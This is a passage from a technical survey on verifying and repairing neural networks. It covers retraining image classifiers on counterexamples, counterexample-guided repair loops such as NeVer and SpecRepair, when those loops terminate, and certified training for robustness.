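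Bosman, Berger and colleagues, in *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, compare the minimum distances directly, examining how they are spread over many images rather than reporting one average per network. They also use a binary search, but check several distances in parallel and cancel queries that another answer has made unnecessary. For 11 of 12 normally trained digit networks, the distances fit a log-normal distribution, which has a long tail of large values. A few very robust images can therefore raise the average a lot, which is another reason not to rely on an average of 35 cases.

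Adversarial training significantly improved the distances in most of the comparisons, which covered digits, CIFAR-10 photographs and German traffic signs. Verifying convolutional networks on the photographs and signs took too much computation to give reliable distributions.

Bosman and colleagues found that their adversarially trained networks generally took more computation to verify, the opposite of the 2017 result. The two studies used different verifiers and networks, so both results can be right. One possible reason for the extra computation is that the nearest adversarial example is farther away in a more robust network, so the verifier has to search a larger neighbourhood, where more ReLUs can switch.

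## Retraining once on counterexamples: digits, photographs, driving scenes

Madry's adversarial training makes new adversarial examples throughout training. A simpler method is to collect counterexamples once, add them to the training data and train the network a little longer. Four research groups tried this, on digits, photographs, driving scenes and computer-generated objects.

Only *Conv-Reluplex* used an SMT solver to find the counterexamples. The other papers tested every version of a photograph, sampled driving scenes or ran gradient attacks. Their results are about retraining on failures in general and cannot show whether a solver's counterexamples make better training data.

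### Turning a solver's answer into an image

Image classifiers usually begin with convolution layers, which slide a small grid of weights over the picture, and pooling layers, which shrink the result. The last layers are fully connected, so every neuron takes all the previous layer's activations as inputs. In *Conv-Reluplex*, Jin Xu and three colleagues run Reluplex only on these last layers. They pass a digit through the earlier layers, record the resulting activations, called features, and check whether the class can change if every feature moves by at most δ.

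For one handwritten 6, Reluplex proved that the network's classification could not change at δ = 0.2. At δ = 0.3 and above, the network could misclassify the 6 as a 5, and at 0.5 and above, also as an 8.

A SAT answer here is a list of feature values, so the method, like DLV, has to work backwards to an image. It starts by undoing the pooling. Suppose a block contains 1, 1, 5 and 6. Max-pooling keeps the largest, 6, but the counterexample has a 4 in that position. The method lowers the 5 and the 6 to 4 and leaves the 1s unchanged.

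This rule can only lower values. If the counterexample has a 7 where pooling returns 6, the rule leaves the 6 unchanged, so the recovered image may not reproduce the counterexample.

The method next handles the convolution by solving a linear program for the image's pixels. If a feature is positive, the weighted sum of the pixels plus the bias must equal it, and if the feature is 0, that total must be at most 0. Every pixel must lie between 0 and 1. If no image meets all these conditions, the method discards the counterexample as spurious.

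More often, many images do. The paper's example has 15 pixels and three equations, which force ten pixels to be 1 and three others to add up to 2. The remaining two pixels can take any value. To choose among the solutions, the program maximises or minimises the sum of all pixels, which gives the brightest or the darkest image. It does not search for the image closest to the original, so δ puts no direct limit on how far the pixels move. The resulting images are very noisy, but people can still recognise the digits.

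The method uses the original Reluplex, and the paper's newest dated reference is from 2018, so the results do not reflect what current solvers can do.

### What the retrained digit network learned

Xu's team generated 200 counterexamples for each of the digits 1, 3 and 6. They held back 100 for each digit and mixed the remaining 300 with 9,700 originals to stop the network from forgetting ordinary digits. They then trained it for ten more passes through the data. This is fine-tuning on a fixed set of counterexamples, though the paper calls it adversarial training.

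Accuracy on the held-out counterexamples rose from 0% to 99.65%. Accuracy on ordinary digits fell from 94.98% to 94.89%, or nine more errors in 10,000 images. The old network actually misclassified every held-out counterexample, which settles the worry about the pooling rule, at least for these images.

This is measure 2, so the held-out images targeted the network's old weights, which retraining had changed. Two other things may have made the test easier. The paper does not state how many different originals the 200 counterexamples for each digit came from, so some held-out images may be close copies of training images. Also, all the noisy pictures in both the training and held-out sets were 1s, 3s or 6s, so the network could have scored well partly by linking this kind of noise to those three digits. Noisy pictures of other digits would have tested for that.

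The researchers also ran Reluplex on the retrained network, for one image of each digit at δ = 0.6.

| Digit | Wrong classes within reach before retraining | Wrong classes within reach after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3, 4, 7, 8, 9 | 7, 9 |
| 3 | 5, 8 | none |
| 6 | 5, 8 | none |

This is much better evidence, because it is a new proof on the retrained weights (measure 4). For the 3 and the 6, no feature values within the limit lead to a wrong class. But it covers only three images, and the neighbourhood is in feature space, whose scale can change with retraining.

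If retraining tripled every feature and divided the weights that multiply those features by three, the network would classify every image as before, but a distance of 0.6 would correspond to only 0.2 on the old scale. For the handwritten 6 described earlier, Reluplex found two reachable wrong classes at 0.6 and none at 0.2, so a change of scale alone could reduce the count from two to zero. The paper does not compare the size of the features before and after retraining, so we can't tell whether something like this happened. A check at a fixed pixel distance would have avoided the problem.

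The experiment also lacks a control, which would be a copy of the network trained for ten more passes on ordinary digits alone. An accuracy of 95% is low for MNIST, so the original network may just have needed more training. *Metamorphic Testing for Object Detection Systems* (2019) includes such a control. It compares a copy of an object detector trained for another 10,000 steps on the same 900 photographs with copies trained for just as long on those photographs plus 900 synthetic ones. It reports that adding synthetic images that had caused errors improved detection. The number of extra steps cannot explain the difference, because it was the same for every copy.

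### Testing every version of a photograph

A real photograph might be blurred, too bright or slightly crooked, and a small distance in pixels or features describes these changes poorly. *Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) presents VeriVis, a tool that checks twelve such changes and needs only the network's outputs.

A photograph can be rotated by infinitely many angles, but this produces only a finite number of different pictures, because the program rounds each pixel's new position to the nearest place in the grid. When a picture of 3 × 3 pixels rotates around its centre, the pixel directly to the right of the centre stays in place until the rotation reaches 30 degrees, when it is halfway to the next row. The corner pixels change place earlier, at about 24 degrees. All rotations smaller than that produce the same picture, so VeriVis has to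 test only one of them.

VeriVis calculates all the angles at which some pixel jumps and tests one picture for each interval between them. For a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels and rotations of up to 2 degrees either way, this gives at most 95,496 angles. Changing the brightness by up to 100 grey levels gives about 200 versions. (The calculation for rotation assumes that the program moves whole pixels. Software that blends neighbouring pixels would produce more versions.)

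If the network assigns the same class to every version, this proves the property for that photograph and that range without a solver. Such proofs were fairly rare. MobileNet, a compact image classifier, was about 71% accurate on 100,000 test photographs, but for only 28.5% of them did it assign the same class under every tested strength of one type of blur.

For the retraining experiment, Pei and colleagues chose VGG-16 and three of the cheaper changes to check, which were blur, brightness and shifts of the whole picture. They did not test whether retraining helps with rotation. They counted the violations for ten random test photographs, retrained the network on violations, and then ran the full search again on the new weights. They chose the training images in two ways:

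- from the same ten photographs that they used for the test
- from other photographs

If retraining and testing use the same photographs, the training set contains the pictures counted in the test, so part of any improvement may be memorisation (measure 1). Using other photographs avoids this. Both versions reduced the number of violations, and the average number fell by up to 60.2%. Pei and colleagues report a drop of about that size even with other photographs.

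VeriVis searches the new network exhaustively, so this is measure 4, and the limits are easier to interpret than a distance in feature space. However, it counts violations, not the share of photographs on which the network is robust. The best result still left about two fifths of the violations. A network that goes from 40 violations on a photograph to 16 is still not robust on it, and Pei and colleagues do not report how many of the ten photographs ended up with none.

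They could also have separated the failures that survived retraining from the new ones it created, since VeriVis tests both networks on the same versions of a photograph, but they give only the totals. They also don't report the retrained network's accuracy on unaltered photographs, or results for a control network trained further on such photographs.

### Braking for a cow

*Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components* (2017) describes a way to find misclassifications that could cause a car to crash. The method simulates the car's braking system once with a perfect image classifier and once with a classifier that is always wrong. If the car avoids a crash only with the perfect classifier, the real classifier's output can affect whether the car crashes in that situation, so the method concentrates its search there.

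In one simulation, the car approached a stationary vehicle at 27 miles per hour from 45 metres away. The classifier missed the vehicle when it was in the middle of the road, and the car crashed. When the vehicle was to one side, the classifier recognised it and the car avoided it. Another classifier failed to recognise a vehicle less than 5 metres away, but this error made no difference because the system relied on radar at distances under 30 metres.

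The researchers then built a simpler system in a driving simulator. A small network sorted camera images into "cow" and "not cow", and the car braked whenever it detected a cow. To find failures, they varied the cow's sideways position by up to 4 metres, its rotation and the amount of red in the image. They sampled these values on a regular grid and with a Halton sequence, which spreads points more evenly than random sampling. They ran simulations with the images that the network had misclassified, and in most cases the car hit the cow.

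In *Semantic Adversarial Deep Learning*, Dreossi, Jha and Seshia (2018) tried to fix this by retraining. The original network was 95% accurate. They added the test images it had misclassified to the training data and trained for 20 passes with each of two loss functions. Both new networks were about 92% accurate on validation images, and the car still hit the cow in the dangerous configurations with either one.

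The small number of added images may explain much of this. The data set had 1,000 road images, 200 of them held back, so 95% accuracy means about ten errors. The paper's accuracies on these errors are all close to multiples of one ninth, which suggests that there were nine images. That is very few for learning about every position, angle and colour of a cow.

The collisions did happen at a lower speed, because the new networks detected the cow earlier. Dreossi and colleagues give no speeds, but a made-up example shows how much earlier detection could matter. A car travelling at 20 metres per second and braking at 8 metres per second squared needs 25 metres to stop. If it detects the cow 10 metres away, it hits the cow at 15.5 metres per second. If it detects the cow 20 metres away, it hits the cow at 8.9 metres per second. Both crashes violate the rule "no collision", but the second has about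 a third of the energy of the first.

This test is closest to measure 2, applied to a whole car instead of a single network. The configurations had already caused collisions when the car used the old network, and the retrained networks did not prevent them. A new search could only have found additional failures.

Another experiment in the same paper shows that accuracy on counterexamples can be misleading. Dreossi and colleagues trained the network without counterexamples, using a loss that ignores an error if the wrong class leads by no more than a set margin. With a margin of 0.1, the network classified 89% of the old network's counterexamples correctly, but only 50% of the ordinary test images, which is no better than random guessing between two classes.

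A network that always answered "cow" could get a similar result if half the images showed cows and most of the old errors were failures to recognize cows. Dreossi and colleagues consider the gain on counterexamples interesting but acknowledge the drop in ordinary accuracy and call the result very preliminary.

All these experiments retrained the network once. *Counterexample-Guided Data Augmentation* (2018), a related paper, proposes adding misclassified images repeatedly.

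### Attacking the retrained network again

Jain, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019) tested retrained networks on both old and new counterexamples in *Analyzing and Improving Neural Networks by Generating Semantic Counterexamples through Differentiable Rendering*. Their results therefore show how far measure 2 can differ from measure 3, a fresh attack on the new network.

They used a differentiable renderer, a program that draws a picture of a 3D model and can also calculate how each pixel changes when the camera turns or the model changes shape. The classifier's gradient shows how the loss changes with each pixel. The chain rule combines the two:

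change in loss per degree = sum over all pixels of (change in loss per unit of pixel value) × (change in pixel value per degree)

A gradient attack can therefore look for a bad camera angle the same way it normally looks for bad pixel values. Jain and colleagues adapted three attacks, all falsifiers: a repeated version of FGSM, a PGD variant they call GD, and the Carlini–Wagner attack (CW).

The pictures showed twelve kinds of objects, such as aeroplanes, benches and cars. VGG-16 classified 98.6% of the unaltered pictures correctly, but only 48.5% of those that CW had altered. Thirty people classified the altered pictures correctly 98% of the time on average, so the original labels were still right.

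Jain and colleagues retrained a separate copy of VGG-16 for each attack, replacing half of the 12,843 training pictures with altered versions and training for another 20 passes. The table gives the percentage of altered pictures that each copy classified correctly. "Old" pictures targeted the original network, and "new" ones targeted the copy in that row.

| Trained on pictures from | FGSM, old | FGSM, new | GD, old | GD, new | CW, old | CW, new |
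|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack (original network) | 52.9 | 54.7 | 65.7 | 68.5 | 48.5 | 48.3 |
| FGSM | 93.6 | 79.7 | 95.5 | 87.1 | 90.7 | 81.9 |
| GD | 93.9 | 83.6 | 94.6 | 91.0 | 92.8 | 79.7 |
| CW | 94.2 | 88.4 | 95.9 | 91.8 | 95.0 | 87.9 |

The original network also has two figures per attack because Jain and colleagues used a smaller sample of 232 pictures for the new attacks.

Every retrained copy withstood attacks much better than the original network, including new attacks and attacks of a different type from the one used for training. The copy trained on CW pictures withstood new FGSM attacks better than the copy trained on FGSM pictures, so the network learned more than the peculiarities of one attack. Accuracy on unaltered pictures stayed close to 98% or higher.

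But the old counterexamples made the copies look more robust than they were. Accuracy was 3.6 to 13.9 percentage points lower on the new pictures in all nine comparisons. The copy trained on FGSM pictures misclassified 6.4% of the old FGSM pictures and 20.3% of the new ones.

It is also unclear how much the attacks themselves contributed. All three mainly changed the camera angle, and Jain and colleagues do not report retraining a classifier on randomly rotated objects. Such a control seems important because one set of rotations, chosen by Halton sampling over a wide range of angles, cut the original network's accuracy to 27.4%, lower than any of the three attacks did. Finding these rotations took more tries, since Jain and colleagues generated five versions of each object and picked the most damaging one.

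They repeated the experiment with ResNet-50, another image classifier, and the gap was much larger. The copy trained on FGSM pictures classified 93.8% of the old GD pictures correctly, but only 33.1% of the new ones. The original ResNet-50 classified 61.2% correctly when GD targeted it, so retraining on FGSM pictures seems to have made the network less robust to GD. The other two copies classified 56.9% and 58.6% of their new GD pictures correctly, also slightly below the original. Against FGSM and CW, the retrained copies did as well as the original or better.

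The comparison with the original ResNet-50 is rough. In the results for new attacks, the row for the original network repeats VGG-16's figures exactly, which looks like a copying error. The 61.2% comes from a separate test on a larger set of pictures. The attacks on ResNet-50 used larger steps than those on VGG-16 and, for GD, allowed the camera to turn three times as far. This may be one reason retraining worked less well on ResNet-50.

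## Verifying and retraining in a loop

One round of retraining removes many known failures, but a new search often finds others. Counterexample-guided repair therefore repeats the check and the retraining until a verifier finds no more counterexamples. That final check is valid regardless of which counterexamples were used in training.

### NeVer and the robot arm

*An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks* (Pulina and Tacchella, 2010) introduced the tool NeVer. *NeVer 2.0* (Guidotti, Pulina and Tacchella, 2020) describes NeVer as the first package to combine training, verification and repair.

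The test case was an industrial robot arm with six joints. A network with three hidden neurons learned from 141 examples to predict the position of the arm's tip along one axis. In every example, the tip was within 0.35 metres of the centre, a range the researchers considered safe. They wanted the predictions to stay in that range for every allowed combination of joint angles.

The hidden neurons use a smooth sigmoid, which is hard for a solver to handle exactly. NeVer therefore cuts the sigmoid's input axis into pieces of width p and replaces the curve on each piece with a box. The sigmoid's slope is at most 1/4, so a box of height p/4 contains the curve. With p = 0.5, for example, an input of 0.7 falls in the piece from 0.5 to 1. The box for that piece allows any output between 0.622 and 0.747, while the true value is 0.668.

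If the solver proves that this coarser, "abstract" network stays in the range, the real one does too. If the solver finds a violation, NeVer runs the real network on the same input. If the real output is in the range, the counterexample is spurious, and NeVer tries again with a smaller p.

NeVer found real violations for limits of 0.35, 0.45 and 0.55 metres, and proved in about six seconds that a limit of 0.575 metres holds. The network's most extreme prediction was therefore at least 0.2 metres outside the intended range. Its typical error on unseen examples was only 0.024 metres, so ordinary testing would have made it look very accurate.

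To repair the network, Pulina and Tacchella added the spurious counterexamples to the training data. This is a slightly odd choice, since the real network does not fail on them. They reasoned that the abstract network is a less precise version of the real one, so an input that makes the abstract network fail may also reveal a weakness in the real one. They report that the retrained networks were safer. According to *Thoughts on “An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks”* (2016), the outputs moved into an interval closer to the safe one.

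The same commentary raises two objections. First, the loop retrains the network repeatedly, which is fine when training takes 0.64 seconds, as it did here, but impractical when it takes weeks. Second, keeping a number in a range doesn't require a loop, because a program can replace any prediction above 0.35 with 0.35. The example also shows how weak a rule can be, since this cut-off satisfies the rule without making the prediction correct.

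NeVer 2.0 was meant to bring the approach to deep networks, using Marabou and two other verifiers to check them. It can retrain networks on counterexamples in the same way, but Guidotti and colleagues' experiments tested pruning networks to make them easier to verify and reported no repairs.

### The loop as an optimisation problem

In Boetius and colleagues' formal version of the loop, θ stands for all the weights of the network and X for the set of inputs that the rule covers. A satisfaction function s maps the network's output to a number that is negative exactly when the output breaks the rule. For the ACAS Xu rule that "clear of conflict" never has the worst (highest) score, s is the highest of the other four scores minus the score for "clear of conflict".

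J(θ) measures how badly the network does its ordinary job. It can be the training loss, or the distance between the new weights and the old ones. The repair problem is then to

minimise J(θ) subject to s(net_θ(x)) ≥ 0 for every x in X

X normally contains infinitely many inputs, so this is infinitely many conditions. The loop works with a finite number of them:

1. Find weights that minimise J(θ) subject to s(net_θ(x)) ≥ 0 for every counterexample found so far. At the start there are none.
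2. Run a verifier to find the input in X with the lowest value of s.
3. If this value is 0 or more, stop. Otherwise add the input to the list and go back to step 1.

The old counterexamples stay on the list because a change that fixes a new one could easily bring an old one back.

A model with one weight θ outputs θ − x for inputs x from 0 to 1. The output must not be negative, and training minimizes J(θ) = |θ|. With no counterexamples yet, the best weight is θ = 0. The verifier then finds the worst input, x = 1, where the output is −1. The smallest weight that fixes this counterexample is θ = 1. No input now gives a negative output, so the loop stops after one repair.

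When the loop stops, the result is also the best possible repair. The final weights minimise J under only some of the conditions, and they happen to satisfy all of them. No other weights that satisfy all the conditions can do better, since they were available in step 1 too. (In practice, step 1 is a training run that finds a good solution rather than a provably best one.)

### Removing the counterexamples

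The simplest way to do step 1 is to add the counterexamples to the training data, as NeVer does. This works with any training program. But each counterexample is then one example among thousands, and the new network may still get it wrong.

*SpecRepair* puts the counterexamples into the training loss as penalties. For counterexamples x₁ to x_N, the program minimises

J(θ) + μ₁ · max(0, −s(net_θ(x₁))) + … + μ_N · max(0, −s(net_θ(x_N)))

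A penalty is zero once its counterexample obeys the rule. Each penalty's weight μ starts at 1, and the program doubles it after a training run that fails to fix the counterexample.

The one-weight model shows why the doubling is necessary. With x = 1 and μ = 1, the loss for θ between 0 and 1 is θ + (1 − θ) = 1, so moving θ away from 0 does not reduce it. With μ = 2, the loss is θ + 2(1 − θ) = 2 − θ, which falls as θ increases, so training moves θ to 1 and the counterexample disappears.

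SpecRepair also keeps the ordinary training data in the loss, so that the network can still perform its original task. Its falsifier uses a general-purpose optimiser to look for inputs where s is negative. In most cases, the slow verifier needs to run only once, at the end.

*Minimal Modifications of Deep Neural Networks using Verification* (Goldberger et al., 2020) describes a third approach. It uses Marabou, without gradient training, to search for the smallest change to the weights that makes the network satisfy the rule.

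The difficulty is that the weights are now the unknowns. In a two-layer network, the second layer multiplies its weights by activations that depend on the first layer's weights, so the formula contains products of unknowns and is no longer linear. Biases are easier because a network only adds them.

In *Incorrect by Construction*, Papusha, Wu and colleagues (2020) therefore kept the weights fixed and used Z3 to look for small changes to the biases. They wanted to introduce an error rather than repair one, so that the network would read one particular image of a 1 as a 7 but still classify ten other images, one of each digit, correctly. The formula contained a full copy of the network for each of the eleven images.

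Z3 took four hours on a small network with 100 inputs. All eleven images got the required classes, but overall accuracy on digits fell from 93.0% to 87.4%. Accuracy on 1s fell from 97.6% to 73.9%, which is not surprising because the query required an image of a 1 to be classified as a 7. Accuracy also fell by about ten percentage points for 4s and nine for 5s. The query included only one example of each of these digits, so it did little to preserve accuracy on them. Rounding the weights to ten bits cut the time to about half an hour per query.

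One advantage of a solver over training here is that it can prove when no change within the limits works. A failed training run doesn't prove this, because it might have succeeded with other settings.

### Repair rates and accuracy

SpecRepair was compared with nRepair, DL2 and the method of Goldberger and colleagues. nRepair sends inputs that break the rule to a modified copy of the network and the rest to the unchanged original. DL2 translates logical rules into a training loss but doesn't check the result, so the researchers ran a verifier on every network afterwards.

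| Task | Method | Repaired and proved | Median accuracy afterwards | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | SpecRepair | 28 of 36 | 99.5% | 10 minutes |
| | nRepair | 29 of 36 | 87.6% | 10 seconds |
| | DL2 | 3 of 36 | 93.4% | 3 hours |
| | Minimal changes (Marabou) | 0 of 35 | – | 3 hours (time limit) |
| MNIST digits | SpecRepair | 100 of 100 | 96.0% | 3 minutes |
| | nRepair | 84 of 100 | 97.3% | 36 seconds |
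| | DL2 | 10 of 100 | 91.9% | 5 hours |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | SpecRepair | 88 of 100 | 69.6% | 71 minutes |
| | DL2 | 100 of 100 | 61.8% | 7 hours |

Because the training data for the collision-avoidance networks are not public, "accuracy" here means how often the repaired network gives the same advice as the original. nRepair fixed one more network than SpecRepair, but its repaired networks' scores were off by about 2,000 on average, versus 0.1 for SpecRepair. nRepair uses only which advice the network selects, not the scores.

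One outlier among SpecRepair's 28 successes agreed with the original network on only 14.5% of inputs, even though its scores had moved by just 0.15 on average. This could happen if the original scores were nearly tied over most of the input space, so that small changes in them were enough to change the advice. The verifier was right to accept this network, since it obeys the rule it was checked against and no rule required the advice to stay the same.

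Every successful repair of these networks was for the "clear of conflict" rule, whose violations the system's developers had judged harmless. None of the four methods produced a proved repair for rule 8, which involved a real discrepancy.

In the image tests, each case involved making a separate copy of the network robust around one image, at an L∞ distance of 0.03. Making one network robust around several images at once was harder. SpecRepair succeeded for all ten groups of ten digits and for three of four groups of 25, but accuracy fell from 97.8% before any repair to about 93%. nRepair failed on every group.

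The CIFAR-10 network, by contrast, improved from 58.6% to 69.6%. It was probably not fully trained when the repair began, so the counterexamples may have contributed little to this gain.

The value of a successful repair depends on which inputs the rule covers. For ACAS Xu, the final proof covers a whole region of situations, but for the digits it covers only inputs close to one image or a handful of images. The results include the repaired networks' ordinary accuracy but not their robustness around other digits, so they don't show whether the repair improved robustness there too.

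### Does the loop always end?

In principle, the loop could run forever, with every round producing a new counterexample. Boetius and colleagues worked out when this can happen. The first four rows of the table assume a verifier that always returns the worst counterexample.

| What is repaired | Rule | Does the loop end? |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression and other linear models | linear, bounded inputs | always |
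| A single ReLU or sigmoid neuron | linear, each input between two limits | always |
| A neural network | bounded inputs | unknown as of 2023 |
| A neural network | unbounded inputs | not always |
| Any of these, if the verifier may return any counterexample | any | not always |

The loop provably stops for linear models. A linear function over a region with flat sides takes its lowest value at a corner, so the worst counterexample is always a corner, and there are only finitely many corners. Step 1 makes the model obey the rule at every corner already on the list, so if the verifier returns one of them again, there is no violation left and the loop stops. With five inputs, each between two limits, there are 32 corners, and the loop needs at most 33 checks. With 784 inputs there are 2⁷⁸⁴ corners, so the guarantee doesn't ensure that the loop will stop in a practical amount of time.

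A single neuron's output can be a curved function of its inputs, but it only rises or only falls as one input rises and the others stay fixed. The verifier can therefore move any worst counterexample to a corner of the region without changing the value of s, and the same argument applies. The argument fails for a network with several layers, because the worst input can be anywhere in the region and can move whenever the weights change.

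Linear models don't need a loop, because one can write down the conditions for all the corners at the start. Boetius and colleagues did this for small linear models that predict where a number stands in a sorted list of 190,000. When the prediction had to be within 100 places, their method produced correct models in 72% of cases, compared with 58% for SpecRepair and 30% for an older method that adds training data. Because the method is exact, we know that no straight line is accurate enough in the other 28%.

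With unbounded inputs, the loop can run forever, finding ever larger counterexamples. Take a network with one adjustable weight θ and two outputs, ReLU(−θ) and ReLU(θ − x), whose sum must be at least 1 for every real number x. Suppose retraining minimizes J(θ) = ReLU(−θ), which is 0 for every θ ≥ 0, while fixing the counterexamples found so far. If the loop starts at θ = 0, the sum is 0 at x = 0, and θ = 1 fixes this counterexample. Then x = 1 is a counterexample, which θ = 2 fixes, and the pattern continues. Setting θ = −1 would satisfy the requirement for every x, but the loop never reaches it because J(−1) = 1.

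The rules used in practice have bounded inputs, so this example doesn't settle the most important case. It does show that if the loop stops for bounded inputs, the reason must be specific to bounded inputs.

### When the verifier returns just any counterexample

Most verifiers stop at the first counterexample they find. Boetius and colleagues show with the one-weight model θ − x that this alone can keep the loop running for ever. Suppose the verifier returns 1/6 in the first round, then 1/4, then 3/10, and in general

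x_N = 1/2 − 1/(N + 2)

Each of these is larger than the current θ, so each is a real counterexample. Step 1 then raises θ just enough to fix it.

| Round | Counterexample returned | θ afterwards | Inputs that still fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 83% |
| 2 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 75% |
| 3 | 0.300 | 0.300 | 70% |
| 10 | 0.417 | 0.417 | 58% |
| 100 | 0.490 | 0.490 | 51% |

θ creeps towards 1/2 and never gets there, let alone to 1, where it needs to be. After every round the model is right on all the counterexamples found so far, and more than half of all inputs still fail. A perfect score on known failures can therefore go with a repair that never gets halfway. The worst counterexample, x = 1, would have repaired the model in one step.

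The sequence is contrived. If the verifier returned a random failing input in each round, θ would come within 0.001 of 1 after about eight rounds on average. A small safety margin would also end the loop. In their experiments, Boetius and colleagues required s to be at least 0.0001, rather than 0, at each counterexample. In this model, every round would then raise θ by more than 0.0001, so θ would reach 1 within 10,000 rounds whatever the verifier returned. A real network has no such guarantee, because retraining it to fix one input can make another fail.

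To find out whether the problem occurs in practice, the researchers modified a verifier called ERAN so that it could return either the first counterexample or the worst. They used SpecRepair's penalties to remove the counterexamples. There were 34 ACAS Xu networks to repair, and 50 tasks in which a digit network had to become robust around 25 images at once. Boetius and colleagues give these shares (two times within 30 seconds of each other count as equal):

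| Networks | Compared by | First counterexample better | Worst counterexample better | Equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | time | 86% | 6% | 8% |
| MNIST | number of rounds | 20% | 56% | 24% |
| ACAS Xu | time | 97% | 0% | 3% |
| ACAS Xu | number of rounds | 18% | 79% | 3% |

Repair with the worst counterexamples took fewer rounds, as the theory suggests, but finding them took so long that the whole repair was usually slower. Stopping each search at the first counterexample repaired every network in both the digit and ACAS Xu sets. Searching for the worst one repaired 96% of the digit tasks and about 82% of the ACAS Xu networks, and the rest ran out of time. Accuracy was almost the same with either method, at about 97.5% for the digits and 99.5% for ACAS Xu.

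Some repairs failed because of time limits or because training could not remove a counterexample, but none failed because the loop repeated endlessly. On a small network that predicts collisions, for example, about one repair in ten failed.

Running a gradient attack first, and the verifier only when the attack finds no more violations, was faster still on the digits. It was the fastest method in 70% of the repairs, compared with 26% for the early-exit verifier alone. The attack was about ten times as fast as the verifier and sometimes found worse violations.

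On ACAS Xu, the same attack generally found no counterexamples. SpecRepair's own falsifier found them about ten times as fast as the verifier, but the whole repair sped up by less than that, because the loop sometimes needed more rounds and the final proof sometimes took longer than without the falsifier.

The SpecRepair paper had earlier reported that more repairs succeeded when the falsifier searched for the worst violation instead of stopping at the first. This need not contradict the later result, because a falsifier can keep looking for a worse violation with little extra computation, while a verifier has to search the entire region to be sure it has found the worst one.

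The balance may also shift as verifiers improve. ERAN accounted for much of the running time here, and current tools answer ACAS Xu queries much faster. A loop could save more time by reusing parts of the previous round's search, provided the solver checks them against the new weights.

### Repeated cycles on road scenes

The loop can run without a verifier, but then there is no clear point at which to stop. *Counterexample-Guided Data Augmentation* tested this approach on an object detector for self-driving cars. A program pasted one to three cars onto photographs of roads and varied 14 settings, such as the cars' positions and the brightness. Because the program placed the cars, every picture came with the correct answer.

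The researchers measured precision, the share of reported cars that were real, and recall, the share of real cars that the detector found. A picture was a counterexample if precision or recall was below 75%. In each cycle they collected counterexamples at random, added at most half of them to the training data, kept the other half for testing, and trained a new detector.

The table shows precision and then recall, in per cent, for the best detector of each cycle. The first set of counterexamples targeted the original detector, the second set the detector after cycle 1, and the third set the detector after cycle 2.

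| Detector | Ordinary pictures | First set | Second set | Third set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.5 / 98.4 | 69.6 / 79.8 | – | – |
| After cycle 1 | 98.8 / 99.1 | 82.0 / 92.2 | 59.2 / 84.1 | – |
| After cycle 2 | 99.0 / 99.4 | 86.5 / 93.4 | 82.2 / 91.9 | 53.1 / 70.2 |
| After cycle 3 | 99.7 / 99.7 | 83.8 / 91.2 | 81.0 / 90.4 | 87.9 / 94.7 |

Each new detector did much better on the counterexamples to the previous one, and none lost accuracy on ordinary pictures. The figures for the second and third sets are low because each set contains only pictures on which the latest detector had just failed, not because the detectors were getting worse.

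A better sign of progress is that counterexamples became rarer. Collecting them took about 6 hours in the first cycle, 14 in the second and 26 in the third, and the researchers gave up on the fourth after more than 50 hours. Each search targeted the current detector, so the longer search times are evidence about failures nobody had found before, at least among pictures this program can produce. If each cycle collected about as many counterexamples as the last, failures were roughly four times rarer in the third cycle than in the first.

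It is less clear whether the detector improved because the added pictures were counterexamples. Training another detector on cropped, flipped and blurred copies of the original pictures raised precision on counterexamples by about 5 percentage points, while adding randomly found counterexamples raised it by 14. But those counterexamples were also new scenes, with new combinations of cars and roads. Training a detector on the same number of new scenes, chosen without regard to failure, would have shown how much of the gain came from the new scenes alone.

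A long search that finds no failures also does not show that few remain. The researchers looked for patterns in the original detector's failures and found, for example, that it often missed white cars driving away on forest roads. When they concentrated on settings like those that had caused failures, 10,000 tries produced 329 failures, compared with 103 for purely random sampling.

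## Training on proved bounds instead of counterexamples

Retraining on counterexamples corrects a network one point at a time. *PaRoT* (Ayers, Eiras and colleagues, 2020) compares this to whack-a-mole. Certified training instead minimises a proved bound on the worst-case loss over a whole neighbourhood of inputs.

### Resisting attacks without a proof

A network can resist strong attacks on most inputs and still be almost impossible to prove robust. In *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, De Palma (2026) adversarially trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 photographs at an L∞ distance of 2/255, or two grey levels. The network correctly classified 88.2% of unchanged test photographs and 73.3% under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks. A verifier with up to ten minutes per photograph could prove only 1.2% of the first 500 robust. For roughly 72%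 of the photographs, the attacks found no adversarial example and the verifier found no proof.

Some of these photographs may have adversarial examples that the attacks missed. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) shows a handwritten 8 for which PGD found no adversarial example in 200 steps from ten random starting points. An exhaustive search found a version within the same distance that the network read as a 2. But PGD missed few failures on the small digit network that Tjeng and colleagues checked completely, so most of the gap probably comes from the verifier.

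Koller, Ladner and Althoff (2024), in *Set-Based Training for Neural Network Verification*, explain that verifiers struggle because each nonlinear step adds an approximation error to their bounds, and these errors build up in a large network. Adversarial training lowers the loss only at the points its attack reaches. The network may also behave well elsewhere, but nothing in the training keeps the bounds tight there. Adversarial training made some small digit networks easier to check than normal training did, but it was not nearly enough for De Palma's larger network.

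### Stronger rules at each point

Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2021) tested in *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property* whether training a network to satisfy a stronger condition makes a weaker one easier to prove. They compared four definitions of robustness, each of which applies to every input x within a distance ε of an image x₀. Here f(x) denotes the network's scores for x.

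| Definition | Condition | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| Classification robustness | The correct class has the highest score | – |
| Strong classification robustness | The correct class scores more than η | η = 0.52 |
| Standard robustness | ‖f(x) − f(x₀)‖ ≤ δ | δ = 10 |
| Lipschitz robustness | ‖f(x) − f(x₀)‖ ≤ L·‖x − x₀‖ | L = 10 |

If the scores are probabilities, strong classification robustness implies classification robustness, because no other class can have more than 0.48. Lipschitz robustness implies standard robustness. At ε = 0.1, the distance used in the experiments, it limits the change in the scores to 10 × 0.1 = 1, a tenth of the δ = 10 that standard robustness allows.

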